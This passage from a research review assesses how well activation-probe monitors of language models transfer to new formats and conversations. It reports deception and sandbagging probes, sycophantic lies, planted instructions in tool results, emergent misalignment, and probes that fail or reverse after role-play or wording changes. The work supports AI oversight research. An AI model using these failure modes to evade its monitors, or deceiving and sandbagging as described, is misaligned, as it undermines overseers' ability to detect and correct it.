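McKenzie and colleagues had much better results on unfamiliar data than Wang and colleagues. McKenzie's team trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, social media posts and conversations with tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.92 on these datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test data.

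GPT-4o wrote the training examples in four languages, in casual, polite, vulnerable and angry tones, and in several lengths and styles. It wrote them in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and was instructed to keep the two as similar as their situations allowed. McKenzie and colleagues also removed examples that depended heavily on telltale words. A classifier based on word counts still classified 88.9% of the training data correctly, but it did much worse than the probe on the other datasets.

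In one experiment within the synthetic data, they trained probes on a single tone, language, length or style, tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This counts against a simple version of the idea that variety in the training data explains the better transfer. However, even the restricted training sets kept a wide range of topics and the closely matched pairs, either of which could have mattered more.

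Work on malicious prompts, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues studied, provides better evidence on varied training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets, trained each probe on 17 of them and tested it on the remaining one. On HarmBench, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B got 43% of prompts right at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last token of the chat template. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model got 7.5% and 29%. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ran a similar test with 13 datasets and three models. Their basic probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 for HarmBench requests and about 0.98 for AdvBench requests.

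Varied training data do seem to help, though part of the gain may come from including a dataset similar to the test set. HarmBench and AdvBench both contain direct harmful requests, and each was available for training when David and Fomin tested on the other. Even with varied data, a large gap remained. In Fomin's study, AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets to 0.912 when they came from different ones. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so the source often revealed the label. Reweighting the examples and trying to remove information about the source did not close the gap.

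Several other differences favoured McKenzie and colleagues' result. Their best probes used every token, while a last-token probe did consistently poorly on the same data. They measured AUROC separately on each dataset, with high- and low-stakes examples from the same source, so an offset between datasets would not lower the score. They used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test data, and discarded the ambiguous cases. They also used other examples from four of the six datasets while choosing their probe design. On the other two, their probes had a strong AUROC of 0.90 on one, but did worse than almost all the language-model monitors on the mental-health posts.

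The probes also still reacted to individual words. One flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without the word "emergency". Calling money laundering "responsible" could stop a probe from flagging a harmful request.

Varied training data explain some of the difference between the two studies, but probably not most of it. Matched pairs, reading more tokens and a more forgiving measure could each account for part of the rest. To separate these factors, a researcher would need to train probes on equal amounts of varied and matched data for the same task, then compare both AUROC and recall on new sources. Both measures are needed because David and Fomin's basic probes ranked HarmBench examples well but caught only 17% to 31% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

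## Transfer tests between chat layouts, instructions and tasks

In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on one kind of text and measures how well it works on another. The two kinds usually differ in several ways, so it is harder to tell why a probe failed than it is with controlled rewording. But transfer tests are closer to what a developer does when building a probe from short examples and then using it on other conversations.

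Some of these tests use frozen probes and others use retrained ones. Retrained probes usually look much better, and their results are easily mistaken for evidence that a frozen probe would transfer.

### Small talk after a lie

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether a probe for false statements still works when the conversation continues. They took 5,202 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "Paris is in Italy", and turned each into three short conversations that end with a true or false reply from an assistant. They then added small talk, a fixed closing phrase or both, which gave 12 sets of conversations in all. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, so a "lie" in this study is a false statement that the model reads rather than generates.

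One study trained linear probes on the last token's activation in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, and always tested them on a topic left out of training. Probes trained on plain sentences transferred well to short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to conversations where small talk followed the lie. Training on short conversations instead didn't help, so the difference between sentences and dialogue wasn't the main obstacle. A more elaborate probe from earlier work also did poorly on the longer conversations.

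Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the last token attends less to the lie when other remarks come between them. They therefore ended every conversation, in training and testing, with a phrase asking the model to consider whether it contained truths or lies. Transfer from short to longer conversations improved greatly for all three layouts and both models, but some transfers between short layouts got slightly worse.

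A control phrase that asked the model to count the letters in the conversation also helped, but less than the question about lies. The question therefore seems to help in two ways. Like any fixed phrase, it makes the probe read the same final words in every conversation, which removes one source of variation. It also prompts the model to carry information about the lie forward to the token that the probe reads.

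Using the phrase in a monitor would take little compute, because the model only has to process a few more tokens. An operator could add the phrase to a copy of the conversation that the user never sees, much as some researchers ask agents follow-up questions. The monitor could instead read the activations on the tokens of the lie itself, which later small talk can't affect. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens didn't test this, and the monitor would need a good rule for combining the token scores.

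### What centring hides

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens obtained their good transfer results with centred activations. Before training and testing, they subtracted the average activation for each combination of format and topic, so that they could study the direction separately from the threshold. The centred test could therefore show perfect accuracy even if a new layout raised every score enough for the probe to flag every conversation at its original threshold.

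A deployed monitor has to score each conversation as it arrives, often without knowing which layout or topic average to subtract. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens acknowledge that their probe would need either a way to infer the right average or a separate constant for each format. Tsatsos found that thresholds for harmful-request probes didn't transfer between datasets, and advises developers to recalibrate the probe and measure its false positive rate on their own data.

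Centring also makes the poor result on longer conversations more convincing, because it rules out a constant offset as the cause. The probe must have failed because either the direction no longer fitted or the last token held less information about the lie.

### Asking the model to judge a statement

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compares a bare sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a prompt that asks whether the sentence is correct before presenting it, then ends with "Answer:". The tasks range from simple facts to counting how many cities in a list are in a given country and sums with up to three operations.

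In Llama 3.1 8B, including a question in the prompt greatly changed the probes' direction. For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question were almost at right angles. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned, so whether the model was answering a question mattered more than the question's wording. Replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a full stop gave similar results, which rules out the final punctuation as the cause.

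The angle between probe directions was again a poor guide to transfer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare sentences and applied them, without retraining, to prompts that included the question. The probes for simple facts lost accuracy sharply at some layers but not at others. The counting probes lost a lot of accuracy at all layers, even though in the last layers their directions with and without the question were more similar than those for simple facts.

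The question also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the model read bare sentences. With a question in the prompt, its mean AUROC on facts was 0.96. This fits the closing-phrase result, where an explicit request to judge the truth also made different inputs more alike to the probe. The question did not solve the harder transfers. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82.

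*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes readouts that predict a model's answer before the model states it. Readouts trained on all the prompt formats together worked. When one format was left out of training, the correlation between prediction and target in that format was only about 0.38 to 0.44. Changing only the words used for the answers did less harm.

Aligning the mean and scale of the activations between formats didn't make these readouts transfer, and sometimes made the correlation negative. Differences in mean and scale therefore don't fully explain the failure, although a better alignment fitted to labelled examples might still have worked.

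### Retraining a monitor on altered transcripts

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor needs the activations from the original conversation or can do as well with an altered copy. Their main task uses posts from people who ask an online forum whether they were in the wrong. The user adds a hint in favour of one answer, and the monitor must predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. In every test case the model gave the hinted answer, so the monitor can't make this prediction from the answer alone.

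Oldfield and colleagues use monitors that are more powerful than linear probes. Each monitor is a small set of extra weights that becomes active only after the conversation has ended, when the researchers append a question about the effect of the hint. The monitor can use everything the model has stored about the conversation. The researchers trained and tested a separate monitor on each version of the transcripts, for two Qwen3 and two Gemma 4 models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

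| Version of the transcript | What changes | AUROC across four models | Average loss compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.96–0.98 | – |
| Serialized | The same words, placed in one user message with tags for each speaker | 0.95–0.97 | 0.004–0.014 |
| System prompt added | A notice that the model will see a replay of an earlier conversation | 0.95–0.97 | 0.005–0.022 |
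| Paraphrased | Another model rewrites the user's post | 0.87–0.91 | 0.067–0.102 |

Changing only the layout reduced the monitors' performance very little. However, Oldfield and colleagues always trained the monitor on the same version they used to test it, so the result doesn't show that a frozen monitor would survive the change. It does show that the information survives in the altered copies, and that a developer with labelled examples in the new layout could probably train a good monitor on them.

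The larger loss from paraphrasing is partly due to a change in the model's behaviour. In 13% to 17% of the test cases, the model answered the reworded post differently when there was no hint, which changed whether the hint made a difference. The monitor read activations from the paraphrased version but had to predict what happened with the original wording, so even a perfect reading could have given the wrong answer.

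Other methods also did worse on the cases where paraphrasing changed the label. A simple baseline, the difference between the model's log probabilities for the two answers, had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 overall, but its AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on these cases than on the rest. Monitors trained on the original activations also did worse on these cases but had the highest average AUROC for all four models. The original activations seem to contain useful information beyond the model's confidence in its answer, though Oldfield and colleagues don't identify it.

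Layout mattered more in the second task, where an agent retrieves a proposed code change containing a planted instruction to accept it. Serializing the user's message, the tool result and the answer reduced AUROC by 0.036 for Qwen3 14B and 0.053 for Gemma 4 12B. Serializing a transcript may therefore reduce AUROC more when it contains tool results, but this test covered only two models, and the Gemma test sets averaged only about 326 cases.

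### The instructions that define a deception probe

To train many deception probes, researchers tell the model to pretend to be honest in one copy of a prompt and deceptive in the other, then supply the same factual statement as the model's reply in both. The probe learns to tell the copies apart. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) removed the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe's input wouldn't reveal whether the statement was true.

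Across 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and choices of tokens, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

These percentages depend on the range of options that Natarajan and colleagues tried. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs, some for a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or forgery, and others that only varied the phrasing. For Gemma, they tried three of the model's 42 layers, all from about the middle of the network onwards. Including early layers could have made the choice of layer look more important.

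They then compared several ways of choosing a probe, using ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain over the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 | – |
| The single best probe on a small validation set | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset, from those built for particular kinds of deception | 0.797 | 0.108 |

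Matched probes gained more than three times as much as one universal probe. But Natarajan and colleagues picked the matched probes by their scores on the same datasets, and the best of many candidates usually scores well partly by luck.

Two further tests suggest that the advantage is real but smaller. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception and tested the probe built for that kind. It beat the default probe in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight. They take this as a sign that developers can reach the higher figure by choosing a probe in advance. That seems too optimistic, since the matched probe lost to the default in a quarter of the cases, even on data designed to suit it.

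A developer may also not know which kind of deception to expect. Running several probes and raising an alarm if any of them fires would cover more kinds, but each extra probe can add false alarms. Extra probes may also add less coverage than expected, because some probes give similar scores. The scores of the 16 probes fell into four groups, and the average correlation was 0.85 within a group of six that included the probes for evasion and forgery.

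The default probe did worst on a dataset in which a model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. Its AUROC there was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and answers truthfully when asked whether the company knew about software problems in one of its aircraft. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe built from instructions to tell overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

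### When transfer is worse than guessing

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem more systematically in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They also added a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, and an "expectation-inverted" dataset, in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a false statement is what the user asked for and a true one counts as the lie.

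On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the other types of truth.

The low score partly follows from the labels. In the expectation-inverted data, true statements are labelled "lie", so a probe that learns to recognise true statements will classify them as lies in other data too. A probe that relied on nothing else would score close to 0. The probe may therefore be detecting the same thing in both settings, and a below-chance score doesn't show that the representation of truth has reversed. The same applies to Jayabahu's secret-bit probe.

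Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did well on each, roughly matching the best individual probes. The probe must have used information about both whether a statement is true and what the prompt called for, because the expectation-inverted labels reverse true and false.

Their explanation is that a model has several truth directions, some working in many domains and others in only one, and that a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of both kinds. To test this, they found directions that worked across domains, removed them from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others. A probe can therefore do very well on its development data without using any direction that transfers.

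The joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain in the test. Its success shows that a shared direction exists, but not that a developer could find it before encountering a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant may make the shared direction harder to find. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the truth types and tested them on sycophantic lies in the same model. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A developer who tests transfer only on a base model could therefore overestimate how well probes trained the same way will transfer in the chat model.

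The direction that transfers best for detection may be a poor choice for steering. On factual questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B along domain-specific directions increased its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 in log probability on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. This is only weak evidence of a general conflict between detection and steering, because both effects are small and directions learned from facts have an advantage on purely factual questions.

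### Negated statements and the choice of layer

Negation can reverse a probe's ranking. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. But their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and recovered in the middle layers.

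An early-layer probe may detect only whether the city and country in a statement belong together, which gives the right answer for plain statements and the wrong one for negated statements. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that does not flip. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and the direction that does not flip accounted for more in later layers.

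Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran a similar test on eight Llama models and six topics, and attributed the differences mainly to the models' ability. Their probes beat chance on negated statements for none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The trend is plausible, although an AUROC just above 0.5 is a low bar. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Probes at a later layer might have beaten chance on more topics.

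### Uncertainty probes on short and long answers

The choice of layer can also affect transfer when it makes little difference on familiar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict which of a model's answers are unreliable. They scored each probe on how well it ranked the answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible ranking. The table gives results on Llama 3.1 8B for a small neural network that reads a middle layer.

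| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A mix of other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None: the model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability only on the dataset it was trained on, so the model's probability is the better choice for unfamiliar questions. For long answers, the model's probability was useless, and the probe was little help outside its training data.

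Linear probes trained separately on each kind of data still worked, so the information was still present. The result for long answers also depends on the grading method. The table uses an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the answers instead, the score for a probe trained on a mix of other datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14, which is still weak.

Stacey and colleagues then varied the probe's design and averaged the scores over two models and a smaller group of datasets. Probes on a middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on unfamiliar data, while probes on the last layer scored 0.52 and 0.06. Averaging activations over the whole answer was barely better than reading its last token on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but the gap was wider on unfamiliar data (0.27 against 0.20). Because the designs differ less on familiar data, a developer who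 tests only on that data could easily choose the less robust one.

This looks inconsistent with the small effects of layer and token choice that Natarajan and colleagues measured. The difference may arise because they left out the earliest and last layers, where Stacey and colleagues found the worst transfer.

### Finding the directions that transfer

If a training set already contains a direction that works elsewhere, a developer would like to find it without collecting new labels. Yoo and Skapars needed new labels to choose the few directions, out of 100, that made their role-play probe transfer well.

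Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose the directions. For each direction, the model was given the eight role-play examples at each extreme, described the contrast between them and rated how well it was likely to carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 directions that got the highest rating in two separate runs. On reports about insider trading, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881, or 78% of the improvement they had achieved with labels. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25% of the improvement with labels.

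The simpler approach of keeping only the directions with the largest weights in the original probe did no better than the full probe. The features that mattered most for role-play were mostly not the ones that transferred. Selecting the features that transfer is a promising way to improve a probe, but the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one training dataset, and the gain was smallest where transfer had been worst.

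Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, report a better result for frozen probes. Their prompts list eight names with a task for each, followed by filler and a question about one name's task. A probe reads the right task from the model's activations. A detector then compares it with the model's answer, and a mismatch suggests that the answer is wrong. The comparison is necessary because the probe's confidence alone was no better at detecting errors than the model's own confidence.

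Across six models, the detector's AUROC in the familiar setting was on average 0.12 higher than that of the model's own confidence. With the probe frozen, the average advantage was 0.10 after a change of vocabulary, filler text or amount of filler, and the detector still did better than confidence on every model. With two changes at once, it did better on five models. On the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.15 lower than that of the model's own confidence.

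These figures don't show that the detector's own AUROC remained stable, because its advantage over a baseline can stay the same while both get worse. The changes were also fairly mild, since the prompts were still artificial lists followed by a question with a one-word answer. The result shows that a frozen probe can be useful outside its exact training conditions, but it doesn't contradict the failures with new layouts and new kinds of lying.

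### How much a retrained probe can tell a developer

Across very different tasks, probes did much better when they had seen labelled examples from the new setting.

| Study | New setting | Frozen probe | Probe trained in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten deception datasets | Mean AUROC of 0.689 | AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten |
| Ying and colleagues | Sycophantic lies in a 70B chat model | AUROC of 0.62 | AUROC above 0.95 |
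| Yoo and Skapars | Sandbagging | AUROC of 0.606 | AUROC of 0.869 |
| Stacey and colleagues | Long answers | 0.03 to 0.12 on their ranking scale | 0.32 on the same scale |

The activations in these tests evidently contained information that the frozen probes could not use. The closing-phrase experiment may be an exception, because adding small talk after the lie could have left less information about it in the last token's activation.

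The size of the gap is harder to interpret because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can learn that dataset's quirks, as probes for harmful requests did in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. The near-perfect scores on nine deception datasets are therefore somewhat suspect, since probes built for particular kinds of deception averaged only 0.797 on the same ten datasets. The difference probably reflects both better detection of deception and recognition of the dataset.

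One probe trained on several formats can replace separate probes for each. This worked for the readouts in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* and for the truth types that Ying and colleagues studied. The probe is less reliable on a format it wasn't trained on. A developer can estimate this loss before deployment by holding out each format in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. The threshold should stay fixed during the test and the activations uncentred, because a new format will arrive without labels or a known average.

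## Tracking representations through a conversation

Each message in a chat adds to the model's context, even when the prompt format stays the same. Researchers can isolate the effect of this added context by freezing a probe, asking the same questions at several points in one conversation and comparing the probe's scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

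### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the true answer. Some were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of a particular conversation. They added each question to the conversation twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded Gemma's activation at the answer. The probe therefore scored both answers, regardless of which one Gemma would have given.

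They trained the probe, a logistic regression, to separate true from false answers to general questions. They then summarised its scores on other questions as a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

Here is the calculation for two questions with invented scores:

| Answer | At the start | Every score 2 lower | After a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
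| Sound travels through a vacuum: No (true) | +2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Sound travels through a vacuum: Yes (false) | −1.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 |
| The Earth is larger than the Moon: Yes (true) | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The Earth is larger than the Moon: No (false) | −0.5 | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| **Margin** | **+5.0** | **+5.0** | **−5.0** |

A constant offset doesn't change the margin, just as it doesn't change AUROC, so a negative margin means that the probe now ranks false answers above true ones, at least on balance.

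### Opposite day

A three-turn joke conversation was enough to reverse the margin between true and false answers. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model's scripted replies play along and get two example questions wrong. A probe trained without any earlier conversation separated true from false answers cleanly at the start, did much worse after the announcement, and scored false answers above true ones after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and Lampinen and colleagues saw similar reversals in Qwen3 14B.

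The factuality probe, like Jayabahu's secret-bit probe, could have learned which answer the model is supposed to give rather than which is true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the training questions, still labelled by what is true, and refitted the probe. The resulting direction identified true answers whether or not the prompt had reversed Gemma's behaviour.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

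Lampinen and colleagues then used the refitted probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a user discusses consciousness with a model. In the other, which a language model wrote, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras (the body's supposed energy centres) and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as if Gemma had written the model's lines.

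The table compares the probe's margin with how often Gemma itself answered correctly.

| Questions | Conversation | Gemma's accuracy with no conversation | Gemma's accuracy afterwards | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Chakras | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
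| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The probe's ranking flipped only on the topic of the conversation, where Gemma's answers also changed most. The chakra result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because whether a model is conscious is disputed and the labels assume an answer. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, following the original user's messages as closely as possible, the margin flipped in much the same way.

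The stability on general facts is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the layer was chosen partly by how well the probe did on general questions within these same conversations. The pattern was similar at most later layers, though, so this choice probably explains little of the stability. An unsupervised method for finding a truth direction was less stable and often fell below chance on general facts after a long conversation.

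### Did the probe fail?

After the chakras conversation, the probe would have rated false claims about chakras as more factual than true ones, so it would have misled an operator who wanted to know whether an answer was true. It did correctly predict what Gemma would say, because Gemma got every chakra question wrong.

The refitted probe can't simply be tracking Gemma's next answer, because it didn't flip on opposite day, when Gemma's accuracy on general facts was only 11.8%. But opposite day is an unusual case, because the user openly asks for wrong answers and nothing in the conversation suggests that the facts have changed. In the chakras conversation, the false claims are asserted in the model's own lines. The refitted direction may therefore represent what is true according to the conversation so far, and training on opposite day would not discourage that.

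Tran (2026, *Not One Belief*) found a milder version of the problem with quiz questions. Tran trained a probe to recognise correct first answers from Qwen2.5 7B, then froze the probe. The user then told the model that it was wrong and suggested an incorrect alternative. On held-out questions, the probe's AUROC for correct answers fell from 0.848 to 0.649. When the user only asked again, the probe's scores rose on answers that stayed wrong, so the probe seemed to follow the answer the model was keeping.

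When asked directly, the model could still judge its answers after the user objected. The probability it gave to its answer being true had an AUROC of 0.852 before the objection and 0.862 after. On unseen questions, the rise on persistent errors held up for Qwen2.5 7B and, after Tran cleaned up the answers, for Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models.

### Changing sides, telling stories and model size

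In another scripted conversation, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin on consciousness questions swung with the side Gemma was playing. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the chakra margin much of the way back, but not above zero. The margin on general facts also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

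Fiction had much less effect. Gemma's representations barely changed after it had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. Strange claims in the context are therefore not enough on their own to cause a flip. But the stories differed from the conversations in more than their framing, so a better test would present the same claims both as fiction and as the model's own statements.

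Larger models changed more. The margins also flipped in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, though less strongly than in the 27B model, and hardly moved in the 4B model. The smallest model may have been worse at using a long context. Size is hard to study in other model families for a similar reason. Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so there was no reliable baseline.

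The set of conversations is small, and all of the results concern factuality except the opposite-day test of ethics. Each topic needs its own questions, and the percentages are consistent with sets as small as 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras. The conversations were also chosen to provoke a change, so they show that a flip can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

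### The same steering vector pushes both ways

Lampinen and colleagues also tested steering. They fitted a new direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether the true answer was "Yes" or "No". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras.

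After the consciousness conversation, the vector still pushed towards "Yes". A developer who had tested it only there would have missed the reversal. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction from the earlier tests controls Gemma's answers, because that direction came from a different token.

### Role-play or changed belief?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which Gemma represents what is true for its current character while its usual knowledge remains available. The alternative is that the conversation has changed what the model treats as true, whoever is speaking. The two-sided argument supports role-play, since a changed belief should not switch back whenever the other side speaks. The correction is weaker evidence because the added text already contains the model's self-criticism, so it doesn't show that Gemma would have retracted the claims unprompted.

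A persona can shift a probe's output even without a long conversation. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained truth and morality probes on uncontroversial statements, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For moral stances that conservatives usually support, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% with the liberal persona and 67–97% with the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high, although one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative persona. As in the chakras conversation, the frozen probes' outputs changed mostly where the persona would disagree.

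If role-play is the explanation, a better probe should still be able to recover what the model would normally say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 personas who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. On Llama 3.3 70B, the existing probes had AUROCs from 0.325 to 0.901. One that read the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored 0.328, down from 0.901 when only the false answers followed a persona prompt.

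Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts, including examples where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. This training is close to the opposite-day refit, but their probe kept ranking true answers above false ones. It reached 0.976, and scored at least 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, the model whose factuality margin had flipped.

The difference could come from the conversations or from the probes. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line persona and a single question, while the chakras conversation contained several turns of false claims. Von Klinski and colleagues also read the token that ends the model's turn, after a full-sentence answer, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the word "Yes" or "No". If the newer probe were run on the chakras conversation, a positive margin would show that the usual answer was still there and that the older probe had missed it.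 A negative margin would be harder to interpret, because a third probe might still succeed.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. A system prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the identity every time, but its truth probe scores changed little. False claims that the figure would have believed scored slightly higher than similar claims the figure would have rejected, but their scores still fell in the range the probe treats as false.

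Sturgeon and colleagues then compared three kinds of further training. They had each model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagree, and separately asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim. In the table, a shift of 1 moves a claim from the average score of false statements to the average score of true ones.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift on the truth probe | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
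|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the character's voice | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough training on the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data that cause "emergent misalignment", or broadly harmful behaviour | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lightly trained characters often withdrew a claim while staying in character, which suggests shallow role-play. But the thoroughly trained characters defended their claims about as often as the misaligned model, despite a smaller shift on the probe, so defending a claim may show only that the model is playing its part well. The rows also use different claims, and the misaligned model's probe shift comes from statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities.

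Researchers could run the same tests after the chakras conversation. The reasoning test would probably be more informative than the challenge, because an objection from the user may itself make Gemma change roles. If a new user described an illness in the same context and Gemma recommended treatment through chakras, that would suggest its belief had changed, whereas doing so only when speaking as the spiritual teacher would suggest role-play.

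For now, role-play fits the evidence better, especially the quick reversals in the argument. If the model is role-playing, developers can try to train a probe that ignores the role, but no probe can recover an answer that the model no longer represents. Until they have such a probe, a frozen monitor makes the same mistake under either explanation.

### The question can change the reading

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question may itself change the model's representations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured this effect in *Don't Ask*, tracking probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity through 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. At the start of the model's reply, probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations depending on whether the user had asked for a rating of the model's state or had sent the real next message.

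A question about the length of the previous response moved the scores just as much, so the emotional subject wasn't the cause. This doesn't directly undermine the flipped margins, because both answers follow the same question and any shift they share cancels out. But the question could still change which role the model adopts, and a monitor applied to ordinary replies may give different results from a probe applied to answers to test questions.

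The affect probes kept working during the conversations. Martorell and Bianchi told the models to respond in, for example, the happiest or the saddest way possible, then removed the instruction before reading the response. The probes ranked the two kinds of response correctly on average for all 32 combinations of model and concept. The contrasts were exaggerated, but the result shows that a growing conversation doesn't reverse every probe.

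### Drift from the assistant persona

Movement along a fixed direction can also be a useful warning. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. They had each of three models answer the same 240 questions as itself and as 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and averaged the activations over the answers:

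Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across the characters

Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more willing to claim other identities, so the axis affects their behaviour as well as describing it.

Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This drift occurred in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

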